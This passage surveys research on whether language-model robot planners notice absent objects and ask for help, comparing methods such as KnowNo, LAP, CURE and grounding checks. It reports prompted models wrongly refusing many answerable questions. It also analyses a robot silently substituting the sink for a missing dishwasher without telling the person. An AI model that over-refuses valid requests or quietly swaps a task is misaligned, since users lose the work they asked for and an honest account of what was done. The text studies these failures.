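False presuppositions are the closest match to missing referents. The six models abstained on an average of 14.9% of them, compared with 41.3% of RoboAbstention's missing referents. People wrote these questions about ordinary rooms, and the absent objects can be easy to expect, such as a teddy bear on a bed, whereas RoboAbstention's are deliberately out of place. The gap fits the idea that models are less likely to question an expected object, but the evidence is weak. The two benchmarks also differ in their models, tasks and prompts, which can change abstention rates a great deal. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 1% of Wu and colleagues' questions,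 while its successor abstained on 26.4% of the instructions in RoboAbstention.

### Doubt in a reply and doubt in the scores

Ambiguity is still the easy case for a help trigger, even though models almost never object to ambiguous references in these benchmarks. The benchmarks measure whether a model expresses uncertainty unprompted, and KnowNo doesn't rely on the model doing so.

Suppose the planner gives "pick up the mug on the left" a score of 0.50 and "pick up the mug on the right" 0.44. To write a reply, the model has to choose one. If it writes "I will pick up the mug on the left", the reply doesn't show the 0.44, and a judge who reads only the reply will record that the model acted confidently. KnowNo uses both scores and, because both are above its threshold of 0.21, asks which mug the person wants. A model could therefore have an abstention rate of zero in its written replies to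 ambiguous instructions, while KnowNo correctly asks for help on every one.

The benchmarks do not show that the scores divide in this way. A model might consistently prefer the nearest mug, just as KnowNo's planner preferred the top drawer, and then the trigger would not fire either. Recording the option scores for RoboAbstention's 420 ambiguous instructions could test this, as could running each instruction many times to see whether the chosen object changes. Yeke and colleagues reran 100 instructions ten times per model, but they compared only whether the model acted or abstained, so a model that chose the left mug five times and the right mug five times would have counted as consistent.

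When an object is missing, a model that writes freely can say so, for example by stating that it sees no dishwasher. KnowNo's scoring prompt allows only a letter, so the same model might give the dishwasher 0.88 when it has to choose from the list, a score that doesn't reflect its doubt.

The designer could therefore make an easy change to KnowNo by adding a permanent option such as "tell the person that something in the request is missing", which would give the planner a clear way to express doubt about an object. The software could also let the planner reply freely first and stop if the reply contains an objection. Neither change would help when the planner has no doubt, and adding options would make needless questions about ordinary instructions more likely.

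### What a different prompt changes

Yeke and colleagues also tested whether prompting could increase abstention, using 1,000 of their instructions and two models. One prompt permitted the model to abstain and listed the situations that call for it, including when a requested object is not visible. Another gave a worked example for each category, plus one example of a valid task. A third combined the two.

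| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| List of reasons to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models and images were the same throughout, so the original failures can't all have happened because the models couldn't see the problem. Part of the cause seems to be that the models tend to comply. A prompt that asks what the robot would do to complete a task implies that the answer should be a plan, and the models mostly gave one until another prompt made refusal an acceptable answer.

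The size of that part is unclear because all 1,000 instructions called for abstention, and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues did not test the new prompts on valid instructions, so their results do not measure how many of those the models would have wrongly refused.

Wu and colleagues did measure this cost, for questions. They tried a short prompt, which mentioned that a question might require abstention, and a detailed one, which listed the possible reasons. They report recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the system declined) and precision (the share of its refusals that were right). Their test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the share of answerable questions that the system wrongly refused is

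wrongly refused = recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1).

For Qwen2.5-VL 7B with no special prompt, this is 0.286 × (1 ÷ 0.769 − 1), or about 9%. The table gives the same calculation for both prompts and for HM-EQA, a system that explores a building before it answers.

| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, original | 29% | 9% |
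| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, short prompt | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, detailed prompt | 62% | 41% |
| HM-EQA, original | 27% | 21% |
| HM-EQA, short prompt | 82% | 65% |
| HM-EQA, detailed prompt | 99% | 100% |

With the detailed prompt, HM-EQA refused practically everything. Its 99% would look excellent in a test that contained only unanswerable questions.

For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap between the two columns is about 20 percentage points under the original prompt, 18 under the short one and 21 under the detailed one. The prompts made the model refuse much more often but hardly better at identifying which questions to refuse. HM-EQA improved with the short prompt, its gap growing from about 6 points to 17, but lost the whole gain with the detailed one.

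The models in RoboAbstention are newer and may separate valid instructions from bad ones more accurately. But even a modest rate of wrong refusals would matter, because most instructions in a home are valid. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 instructions are bad, and that a prompted planner refuses 94% of the bad ones and 10% of the valid ones (the 10% is an invented figure). The planner would refuse 47 bad instructions and 95 valid ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes.

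For models that turn instructions directly into movements, a prompt to check the task first may not increase caution. *ConflictVLA-Bench* tested eight of them on 1,413 impossible tasks, with and without an instruction to check that the task made sense and to hold back if it didn't. The extra instruction had no consistent benefit, and some models did worse on valid tasks with it. The conflicts in the impossible tasks reduced completion of the original task by 17 to 56 percentage points, but the arm often still headed for its usual target, so the drop is not evidence of caution.

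### Learning to refuse from the wording

Training a model on examples of good refusals looks like a more thorough solution than prompting. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B this way, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 27% to 83%. Its precision also rose, from 78% to 89%, so it was not simply refusing more often.

After retraining with randomized images, the model still declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, with almost the same precision. A version trained on text alone declined 86%, and so did a small text classifier that had never processed an image. The models had learned to recognize unanswerable questions by their wording. Words such as "who" and "design" were strong clues.

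A planner can't tell from the wording of a request whether an object is present. "What shape is the mirror?" can be answered in a room with one mirror but needs a follow-up question in a room with three, yet the trained model gave the same reply in both. "Put the mug in the dishwasher" also reads the same whether or not the kitchen has a dishwasher. A planner trained to recognize suspicious wording might ask for help when told to get a rubber duck, since that request is odd in most workshops, but it would have no reason to question the dishwasher request.

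If a text classifier can identify most of the unanswerable questions in AbstainEQA, a high score on that benchmark does not show that a model used visual information about the room.

### The wheelbarrow example

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in April 2026, describes a small demonstration in which three models had to point to various items in a picture of tools. The list included a wheelbarrow and a Ryobi drill, neither of which was in the picture. The older Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 hallucinated a wheelbarrow, while version 1.6 did not point to either missing item.

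A wheelbarrow belongs with garden tools much as a dishwasher belongs in a kitchen, so this case is closer to the mug example than anything in RoboAbstention's missing-referent category. It is also a single picture, chosen to advertise a new model, so it is weak evidence of how often either version makes this mistake.

The same version 1.6 went ahead with 68% of RoboAbstention's missing-referent instructions, even though the missing objects were deliberately implausible. The difference may lie in the task, since a model pointing to items on a list can leave out a missing one, but a model describing how it would fetch an item has to raise the objection unprompted. This fits the idea that models fail partly because they tend to comply, although the two tasks used different images and objects.

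Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, the successor to version 1.6, on July 30, 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a benchmark that covers, among other things, whether a model assesses physical feasibility and asks people for clarification. The announcement gives no figure for requests that involve absent objects. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), refers readers to a separate safety report for results on "uncertainty resolution". Version 1.6 is no longer available, according to the developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER* (Google). RoboAbstention's 16.5% therefore describes a withdrawn model, and it is unclear whether the current one does better.

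### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how often a confidence-based help trigger fires when a plan depends on an absent object. KnowNo's kitchen tests included no requests for missing objects, and the studies that did include missing objects evaluated the text the models wrote, not their option scores. The claim that the trigger often fails to fire when an expected object is absent is therefore an inference from how the scores work and from confident errors in other tasks.

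The experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could take 200 kitchens with a dishwasher, make a second version of each without one, and give the planner the same instruction in both. The researcher would set the threshold for asking for help using ordinary calibration cases, then report the difference in how often the robot asks in the two versions. If it asks in 20% of kitchens of both kinds, the missing dishwasher is not prompting its requests. With 200 kitchens of each kind, a rate near 30% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

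The same kitchens could help separate the causes. The person would name the dishwasher in one set of runs and say only "Wash the mug" in another. Repeating both sets with a surprising object, such as a rubber duck, would test whether errors about expected objects really are harder to catch. The robot's questions would also be worth recording, because "Is there a dishwasher?" would solve the problem, while asking the person to choose between the dishwasher and the bin might only confuse them.

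The software released by Yeke and colleagues would produce many of the necessary instructions if its request for surprising absent objects were replaced with one for expected absent objects. But people would have to check the labels, because a vision-language model listing what is missing from a kitchen may wrongly treat a dishwasher as present, or may list one that is only outside the picture.

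## Weighting the planner's confidence by whether its objects are present

A planner would ask for help about absent objects more often if every step that used one had its confidence score lowered. In *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, Mullen and Manocha (2024) try to do this by multiplying each option's confidence score by a feasibility score. They presented a later version, retitled *LBAP*, at a robotics conference in October 2025. Its abstract drops the word "feasibility" and describes the method as Bayesian inference that accounts for "scene grounding and world knowledge", but the main result is the same.

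LAP starts in the same way as KnowNo, with lettered options and the probabilities of their letters. Then

weighted score = confidence score × feasibility score.

The software keeps every option whose weighted score is above a threshold. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks a person if none or several remain.

### Three feasibility scores

The 2024 version defines feasibility in three ways. The simplest depends only on the scene description. If O is the set of objects in the description, then

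membership score = 1 if every object in the option is in O, and 0 otherwise.

This weighting requires no extra model call or second look at the room, but it gives zero to real objects that are out of sight. If the software matches exact words, it also gives zero to objects listed under another name, such as a "washing machine" listed as a "washer". "An option not listed here" names no object, so it keeps its full confidence score.

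The detector score uses the camera. A vision-language model such as CLIP or ViLD, which can search an image for any object given its name, estimates the probability that each of the option's n objects is there. The score is the average:

detector score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n.

Averaging the objects' probabilities is a poor choice, because a step fails if even one of its objects is missing. If the detector gives the mug 0.98 and the dishwasher 0.10, the average is 0.54, although the step has at most a 10% chance of success if those probabilities are accurate. Multiplying a confidence score of 0.93 by the average lowers it only to 0.50, while multiplying it by the lowest probability would lower it to 0.093.

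To handle objects that appear under two names, Mullen and Manocha also set the score to zero if the detector finds the "dishwasher" in the same part of the image as an object already in the scene description, such as a cupboard. This could catch the mistake when a cupboard looks like a dishwasher, provided the description correctly calls it a cupboard.

For the prompt score, a language model receives the scene description, one candidate step, and the question "Is this possible and safe given the provided knowledge of the scene?" The score is the probability of the answer "True". Unlike with KnowNo's letter scores, the model evaluates each step separately. The score can also reflect dangers that a list of objects can't, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

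In the main experiments, GPT-4 both generated the options and judged them, so an expectation that kitchens have dishwashers could cause errors in both steps. The published prompt includes two worked examples, a metal bowl in a microwave (false) and picking up an orange (true), and neither involves an absent object.

### How weighting changes the mug example

In the invented cases below, the visitor again asks the robot to put the mug in a dishwasher that the kitchen doesn't have. The scene description is correct, the feasibility score is the membership score, and the threshold is 0.05. The two columns of scores differ only in the planner's confidence about the dishwasher.

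| | Dishwasher at 0.93 | Dishwasher at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the mug in the dishwasher | 0.93, weighted to 0 | 0.91, weighted to 0 |
| Put the mug in the sink | 0.04, unchanged | 0.06, unchanged |
| Put the mug in the cupboard | 0.03, unchanged | 0.03, unchanged |
| Robot's response without weighting | Heads for the dishwasher | Asks "Dishwasher or sink?" |
| Robot's response with weighting | Asks for help | Puts the mug in the sink |

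When the planner gives the dishwasher a confidence of 0.93, weighting works as intended. It removes the only option that passed and no other option replaces it, so the robot asks for help. The software also records which object was missing from the description, so the robot could say that it can't find a dishwasher.

When the planner gives the dishwasher a confidence of 0.91, weighting makes things worse. Without it, the robot would have asked a question that gave the visitor a chance to notice the mistake. Weighting leaves only the sink as an option, so the robot puts the mug there without telling anyone. A mug in the sink does little harm, but this is the same kind of silent substitution as turning on the shower when there is no washing machine.

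Lowering the threshold usually makes a robot more cautious, but here it can make the robot less cautious. With a threshold of 0.07, the sink's score of 0.06 would not pass, and the robot would ask for help in both cases.

A full Bayesian calculation would also divide each weighted score by the total, so that the scores sum to one again. LAP's formula leaves out this step. With it included, the sink and the cupboard would score 0.57 and 0.43 in the first case and 0.67 and 0.33 in the second, and the robot would ask both times. But if the original scores were 0.910, 0.088 and 0.002, the sink would end up with 0.98 and the cupboard with 0.02, and the robot would again use the sink without asking.

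A more dependable change would be to make the robot ask whenever weighting removes the planner's first choice. The robot would then ask some unnecessary questions about washers and washing machines, but it would not quietly replace what the person requested.

In a third case, the object detector mistakes the white cupboard for a dishwasher and adds "dishwasher" to the scene description. The membership score is now 1, so the planner's confidence in the dishwasher stays at 0.93 and the robot acts as it would without weighting.

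The other two feasibility scores rarely reach zero, so they may also leave a confident error in place. A confidence score of 0.93 would fall below the threshold of 0.05 only if the probability of "True" were under about 0.054. If the model were doubtful about the dishwasher and gave "True" a probability of 0.30, the step would still have a weighted score of 0.28.

### The experiments with LAP

Mullen and Manocha ran their first tests on KnowNo's simulated tabletop. They tried thresholds from 0.0000001 to 0.7 and compared how often each method asked for help at the same success rate. At 60% success, the membership score reduced requests for help to 8.9%, from 30.1% with KnowNo. The detector and prompt scores did worse than the membership score.

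That is a large reduction, but 60% is a low success rate for a robot. At 77%, the much simpler "Certain" or "Uncertain" label nearly matched LAP.

The physical test used KnowNo's kitchen tasks and a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It had no arm, so a person lifted the chosen object into a basket on the robot. A task counted as a success if the robot indicated the right action, drove to within a metre of the target and turned to face it. Multiplying the membership and prompt scores gave the best results. At 70% success, the robot asked for help in 42% of cases, compared with 63% for KnowNo, a relative reduction of one third.

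Because both experiments used KnowNo's tasks, neither tested requests for missing objects. In the kitchen experiment, Mullen and Manocha noticed improvement on tasks with a safety risk, which they attribute to the prompt score. In the tabletop experiment, the membership score may have removed options that used a vague word from the instruction, such as "cube", as the name of a separate object. Asking fewer questions about blocks and bowls is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the robot would stop when a dishwasher is missing.

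Even if the tests had included such cases, the help rate would not have reflected all of the benefit. Mullen and Manocha count a request for help only when more than one option remains, although their robot also asks when none remain. If the robot stopped to ask about the dishwasher, its request would not count toward the help rate. The case would presumably also count as a failure, because the prediction set would not contain the correct option.

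Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo often asked for clarification when the prompt called for a list of options, which limited its success rate. Some of those requests may have been sensible.

LAP also has no coverage guarantee, because Mullen and Manocha did not calibrate the threshold. A designer could add a guarantee using conformal prediction, which works with any score, but the scores in the calibration cases would need the same weighting. If the correct option scored zero in too many of those cases, perhaps because of mismatched names, the threshold would fall to zero and every option would pass.

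Almost all the tests assumed perfect perception, which Mullen and Manocha name as the method's main limitation. In the one exception, the vision-language model LLaVA wrote the descriptions of 20 scenes. They kept this trial small because someone had to check every description by hand. In four scenes, LLaVA described objects that were not there, and the detector score was "very useful" for screening these out. In the other scenes, the membership score still worked better.

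This is the only test of LAP that resembles the third mug case, and the result is plausible. The membership score can't reject an object LLaVA has added to the list. The detector score comes from a different model that examines the image, so it won't necessarily repeat LLaVA's mistake. But Mullen and Manocha do not report how many invented objects it removed, or how many real ones it removed by mistake. With only 20 scenes, the true rate of scenes with invented objects could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

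### Introspective Planning

Instead of correcting the confidence score afterwards, a designer can try to improve the reasoning that produces it. Liang and colleagues do this by giving the planner worked examples from similar tasks:

1. People mark the valid options for 400 practice tasks.
2. A language model receives each task with its valid options and writes an explanation of why they are valid. The software stores the explanations.
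3. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three stored instructions closest to it in meaning and adds those examples to the prompt.
4. The planner generates options and explains which ones fit. It then either states its answer directly or scores the options for conformal prediction.

The model writes its explanations after learning the answers because explanations written without them were often misleading.

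Liang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, including some with safety risks. The target success rate for conformal prediction was 85%. The last two columns measure how often the planner asked when the instruction was clear and how often it was wrong when it was certain.

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Asked when the instruction was clear | Wrong when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
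| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective Planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective Planning with a direct answer | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The 35.3% and 21.6% figures are shares of different totals, the tasks in which each planner was certain, so the drop does not by itself show a reduction in confident errors. KnowNo was certain in at most 22.5% of tasks, so its confident errors made up at most about 8% of all tasks. Introspective Planning with conformal prediction was certain in up to 37% of tasks, so its confident errors also made up at most about 8% of all tasks. The worked examples removed many needless questions, but there is no sign that they reduced the number of confident errors. The direct answers had confident errors in only about 1% of tasks, although they come with no guarantee.

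When the dishwasher is missing, the main difficulty is that the software chooses examples by comparing only the instructions, not the scenes. It therefore retrieves the same three examples for "Put the mug in the dishwasher" whether or not the kitchen has a dishwasher. If all three come from kitchens that have one, their explanations may make the planner more confident.

The planner still has the scene description, so a written explanation could mention that no dishwasher is listed. Examples with absent objects would probably make this more likely. Liang and colleagues' tasks include instructions that the robot should refuse, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, but none of the listed types involves a missing object. They also tested new scenes with objects that were unfamiliar to the system but present in the room, and direct answers succeeded in 92% of these scenes. Liang and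 colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish between types of uncertainty, which could make it unsafe where mistakes are serious.

Yin and colleagues reran Introspective Planning on KnowNo's kitchen tasks with a Llama model and found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between its confidence and actual success, so the confidence scores gave almost no indication of which plans would fail. They suggest that Introspective Planning's high initial success rate may explain the low correlation.

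### CURE

Yin and colleagues' own method, CURE, estimates three quantities separately: how ambiguous the instruction is, how unfamiliar the task is and how likely the plan is to succeed. It combines them as

uncertainty = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × ambiguity) × p + 30 × unfamiliarity,

where p is the expected chance of success. Yin and colleagues chose the weights 0.6 and 30 by trying different values on the kitchen tasks.

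All three estimates use the internal activations of a Llama model that has processed the instruction, the scene and the plan. One small network, trained on labelled examples, estimates ambiguity and success. To measure unfamiliarity, CURE uses two more networks, one with fixed random weights and another that is trained to reproduce the first one's output on known tasks. On tasks unlike those, the two outputs tend to differ more, and the size of the difference is the unfamiliarity score.

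CURE's uncertainty estimates correlated more strongly with success than KnowNo's, with rank correlations of 0.454 versus 0.336 in the kitchen and 0.635 versus 0.302 on the tabletop. Much of the kitchen improvement seems to come from detecting ambiguity, since a yes-or-no judgement of whether the instruction was ambiguous reached a correlation of 0.433 by itself. Adding unfamiliarity to the other two estimates raised the correlation by less than 0.04 in either setting.

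The request for the dishwasher is neither ambiguous nor unfamiliar. With both of those terms near zero, the formula reduces to

uncertainty = 1 − p.

If the network estimates p at 0.95, the uncertainty is 0.05, compared with 0.62 for an ambiguous instruction with the same p. CURE would therefore flag the missing dishwasher only if the network had learned that plans fail when they use objects outside the scene description. It could learn this because its input includes both the scene and the plan, but it would need training examples of such failures, and KnowNo's tasks don't include any. Yin and colleagues also say that the network does not generalize well and must be retrained for each set of tasks.

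The unfamiliarity score might help a little if most of the known kitchens had a dishwasher. The score has a weight of 30, so a 0.01 increase in the mismatch would add 0.30 to the uncertainty. But the score responds to anything unusual, so a missing kettle could raise it just as much, even though the robot doesn't need a kettle to put a mug away.

A slower version of CURE also prompts a language model to judge ambiguity. The model receives a list of the objects in the scene and a few fixed locations, and picks the items and destinations that fit the task. CURE treats the instruction as clear if the model picks one item and one destination, and as ambiguous if it picks several of either. This rule does not cover a request for which no destination fits. If the model chose the sink because the dishwasher was not on the list, CURE would record the instruction as clear.

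## Checking for an object separately from the planner

A grounding check tests whether each object named in a plan is in the scene, without using the planner's confidence score. Adjusting the planner's confidence in "put the mug in the dishwasher" does not establish whether the kitchen has a dishwasher.

### What the check needs

The check has to establish whether the object is present, with a question such as "Is there a dishwasher in this picture?" The question "Is this a good step?" leads a model to compare the dishwasher with the sink, and "Is the dishwasher open?" presupposes that there is a dishwasher.

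The separate check must also use current evidence from the room. LAP's detector score does this because it uses the camera image, but LAP's membership score does not.

The hardest requirement is that the check should not share the planner's errors. The chance that a false object gets past both of them is

P(both wrong) = P(planner wrong) × P(check wrong, given that the planner is wrong).

A designer can't determine from a check's average error rate how often it will fail when the planner is already wrong. The check might wrongly confirm an absent object in 10% of all kitchens but in 60% of those where the planner also believed the object was present, because both mistake the same white panel under the counter for the object.

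Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* that no confidence measure taken from a model can independently assess that model. Token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement between repeated answers all come from the same parameters that produced the mistaken answer. A second model provides a more independent check, but two models trained on similar pictures of kitchens will probably share some biases. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer has to measure it on cases where the planner is wrong.

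### A thousand plans

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans and 50 of them depend on an absent object. A check that misses 10% of absent objects lets 5 of those plans through. A check that shares the planner's expectations and misses 60% lets 30 through.

The check must recognize real objects as well as catch absent ones. If it recognizes each real object 95% of the time, a typical plan names four objects, and its errors on them are independent, it passes a sound plan with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. It would therefore wrongly flag about 18.5% of the 950 sound plans, or about 176.

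Even the better check would then raise 221 flags, and only 45, about one in five, would be right. If the robot asked a question for every flag, most would be about objects in plain sight. People would probably get used to answering "yes" without looking, and might do the same when the robot asked about the missing dishwasher.

The designer has several ways to cut the false flags. All the figures below start from the check that misses 10% of absent objects.

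| Version of the check | Sound plans wrongly flagged | Faulty plans let through |
|---|---|---|
| One look at all four objects | 176 | 5 |
| One look at two objects, if the robot has already handled the other two | 93 | 5 |
| One look at all four, with 99% recognition of real objects | 37 | 5 |
| A second look at any object that the first look did not find | 9 | 9 or 10 |

The second look is the most attractive option. It leaves about 50 flags, of which four in five are right. But it also gives the robot another chance to wrongly conclude that an absent object is present, so more faulty plans get through. The figures are also valid only if the two looks fail independently. If an open door hides the real dishwasher from both positions, the second look will miss it too.

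### Scoring perception and decisions separately

In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a system that looks again when its perception is uncertain. They tested it mainly on driving, with the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. The system computes a perception score for what the model has recognized and a separate decision score for the plan.

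The perception score starts from the confidence that an image classifier gives to each possible label. In 542 simulated driving images containing 3,000 objects, the researchers recorded how much confidence the correct label received. For a new object, the system takes the confidence of the runner-up label, r, and computes

perception score = share of the recorded objects whose correct label had a confidence above r.

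If the score is below 0.7, the vehicle turns its camera, switches to another one or waits briefly, then tries again. The vehicle carries out a plan only if the decision score also reaches 0.7. The decision score comes from asking the model whether its plan obeys ten driving rules. The researchers calibrated the model's answer on 400 images, using a program that formally checks plans against the rules.

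A stricter threshold buys accuracy with extra looks. In simulation, with the same threshold for both scores, Bhatt and colleagues found:

| Threshold | Objects identified correctly | Average number of extra looks | Chance that a plan obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 0.3 | 85.7% |
| 0.7 | 84.2% | 1.2 | 95.9% |
| 0.9 | 94.7% | 3.6 | 98.1% |

On 50 real driving scenes, looking again raised the average perception score from 0.842 to 0.936. The clearer pictures barely improved the decision score, which rose from 0.279 to 0.306. It reached 0.955 only after the researchers trained the model further on plans that passed the formal check. After this training, 4 of the 50 plans still broke a rule, but all 4 had decision scores below 0.7, so the vehicle would not have carried them out.

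A confidently wrong label passes this test. Suppose the classifier gives a white cupboard door 0.95 for "dishwasher" and 0.03 for "cupboard". The perception score might be 0.97, because the correct label scored above 0.03 for nearly every recorded object. The score would still be 0.97 if the two labels were swapped, since the formula uses only the runner-up's number. The system looks again when two labels have similar scores, much as a help trigger fires when two possible steps have similar scores.

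The paper describes the score as a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, derived from conformal prediction. That claim seems too strong, because the usual guarantee requires the designer to fix the error rate before the new case arrives, but here the new image determines it.

In one of their examples, the instruction was to turn right at a stop sign, but the scene had a traffic light and pedestrians and no stop sign. The original model planned to pay attention to the stop sign and turn. After training on filtered data, the model planned to wait for the green light. The improvement came from the training rather than from a second check of the scene, and the prompt already included worked examples in which a named sign or light was absent.

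### Keeping doubt about what the robot has seen

Several newer systems carry visual doubt into the plan itself. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, present RoVLaP, which stores each visual fact as a probability. For a fact such as "the cabinet is open", GPT-4.1 can answer "true", "false" or "null", where "null" means that the image does not settle the matter. If "null" is the most probable answer, the system records p = 0.5. Otherwise p is the probability of "true" as a share of "true" and "false" together. Each new image then updates the fact:

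new odds = old odds × p ÷ (1 − p).

An uninformative image leaves the odds unchanged. RoVLaP next collects the most probable states of the room until their total probability reaches a chosen level, then searches for a single plan that works in all of them. In one task, a bowl might be inside a closed cabinet, so RoVLaP opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is there.

On simulated household tasks, RoVLaP succeeded in 86.7% of simple, 57.1% of medium and 66.7% of hard cases. A version that treated every visual answer as certain succeeded in 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. The gains are large, but the hard-task percentages could come from as few as nine trials.

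Azran and colleagues report overall success but do not report confident false detections separately. The update rule suggests that these would be a problem. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 that the cupboard door is a dishwasher, one image moves the odds from even to 19 to 1, and a second similar image moves them to 361 to 1, so repeating the mistake makes the robot more certain of it. The paper's proof that repeated observation leads to a workable plan assumes that whenever the model's answer is informative, it gives the right answer a higher probability by some margin, and that assumption fails here. RoVLaP rechecks the safety of each action as it goes, in case its certainty fades as the robot gets closer, but a door that closely resembles a dishwasher may still look like one from nearby.

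A missing dishwasher is also a problem, because no plan can put a mug in a dishwasher that isn't there. If the states with and without a dishwasher are both probable enough to count, the planner will find no plan that works in both. That would be a good time to ask a person, but the paper instead suggests that the user can adjust the required probability. Lowering it could exclude the state without a dishwasher, so that the planner again plans as if there were one.

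*Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler record in which each fact is known true, known false or unknown. Its planner can choose actions purely to gather information, such as opening a drawer or weighing a sealed box. In ten runs of each task, it succeeded 80% of the time at clearing out a drawer and 70% at finding empty boxes by weight, compared with 10% and 0% for the best alternative. But the planner assumes that perception is accurate, and it can plan an information-gathering action only for a fact marked unknown. Once the detector has marked "there is a dishwasher" as known true, the planner cannot plan an action to check it.

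### New views and past mistakes

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes VAP-TAMP, a system that checks the conditions for each action before the robot starts and the results afterwards. To check that a cup is on a table, the system puts five differently worded yes-or-no questions to a vision-language model. If the answers disagree, the model suggests a direction, such as left or closer, and the robot moves and tries again. If they agree, the model must also confirm that the view is good enough. When the robot has used all its allowed views, the system accepts the latest majority answer.

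In 100 real trials of household tasks such as fetching a cup and cutting a lemon, VAP-TAMP succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. Something went wrong in 72 of the trials, for example when someone moved an object or the gripper dropped it, so the trials were a fair test of recovery, but they did not test confident false detections. Oloo and colleagues assume that the robot can detect the objects it needs, and the same model supplies the answers and judges the view. If the model mistakes the cupboard for a dishwasher under all five wordings and approves the view, the robot goes ahead.

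Zhang and colleagues' system has the most independent check. It judges the model's reliability from a record of its past performance rather than by asking the model. The researchers first run the model on labelled images and store which answers were right and wrong. For a new request, the system finds stored cases with similar wording and pictures, gives the closest ones the most weight, and estimates how likely the model's choice is to be correct. Suppose the model has identified 40 similar white panels as dishwashers and was right about 22 of them. Its new choice then gets a probability of roughly 55%, however high the model's own confidence. If there are few similar cases, the system reports that it lacks evidence.

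They tested this on a robot that had to pick objects from a table or a cluttered pile, following loose instructions such as "pick all medical objects". Each method had 70 trials. The results table shows the number of grounding failures, in which the robot matched the instruction to the wrong object, and the total number of failures.

| Method | Grounding failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 26 | 29 |
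| GPT-5.1 with the researchers' perception system | 28 | 31 |
| Three versions with the record of past cases | 2 to 9 | 2 to 11 |

Better perception software did not help GPT-5.1, which still committed to wrong objects too early. This is good evidence that a separate estimate can catch confident errors about which object is which. Part of the gain depends on a person's answers to the robot's questions, and the researchers assumed that person was reliable.

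The method relies on a detector to propose every plausible object and assumes that the target is among them. It could in principle reject all the proposals, but the experiments did not measure how reliably it does so when the target is missing. The record also has to resemble the robot's surroundings. When the researchers tested the model Molmo on everyday photographs using a record from a robotics dataset, the benefit mostly disappeared. A robot maker would need labelled examples of kitchens with a cupboard where a dishwasher was expected.

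### Why absence takes longer to establish

One clear sighting is enough to show that a dishwasher is present. To show that it is absent, the robot has to rule out everywhere it might be. Suppose again that 90% of kitchens have a dishwasher, and that the robot has searched a share c of the places where one could stand. If it would recognize a dishwasher in any of those places, and all the places are equally likely, then after an unsuccessful search

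chance that there is one = 0.9(1 − c) ÷ [0.9(1 − c) + 0.1].

After the robot has searched 70% of the places, the chance that the object is present is still 73%. It drops to 47% after 90% of the places and to 8% only after 99%. For a rubber duck, which only 5% of kitchens contain, searching 70% of the places brings the chance below 2%. The robot therefore has to search the most to confirm the absence of the objects that planners are most likely to invent.

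Su and colleagues built the VLN-NF benchmark from instructions to find an object in a particular room, changing the named object to a plausible one that the room lacked. The benchmark includes 718 pairs of possible and impossible instructions for buildings that the models had not trained on.

Their warning about simply adding a "not found" option is based on tests of DUET, an existing navigation model that they trained on example searches. DUET reached the right room in 53.8% of runs, but it both reached the right room and gave the right final answer, "found" or "not found", in only 33.8% of all runs. On average, it viewed 69.5% of the room's objects before it stopped. A route can show a model where to go but doesn't clearly show when the search is complete.

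The ROAM system uses a trained model to reach the room and a language model to direct the search inside it. It viewed 82.1% of the objects and got both the room and the answer right in 37.6% of runs. When the stronger GPT-4o directed the search, the share of fully correct runs rose to 41.4%, but the path inside the room more than doubled in length.

ROAM also reported "not found" for objects that were there. In 55.7% of these errors, this was because it had failed to reach the right room. Uncertain recognition caused another 31.0%, and poor control of the search caused 13.3%.

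### Could the arm do the checking?

A simpler option is to let the robot attempt the task. If there is no dishwasher, the motor policy (the model that controls the arm) might stop or fail, and the robot could treat that as a sign that the dishwasher is missing.

The evidence is discouraging. The *LIBERO-PRO* policy that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing also grasped a can of alphabet soup when the researchers put one in the bottle's place. For two of the three policies tested, success fell to zero when the researchers moved objects more than about 0.2 simulator distance units from their usual positions. For the third, it fell to zero beyond about 0.4.

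A grasp can fail because the object is absent or only because somebody has moved it, and it can succeed on the wrong object. The missing-bottle result is an example without a failure rate, but the position tests support the same conclusion.

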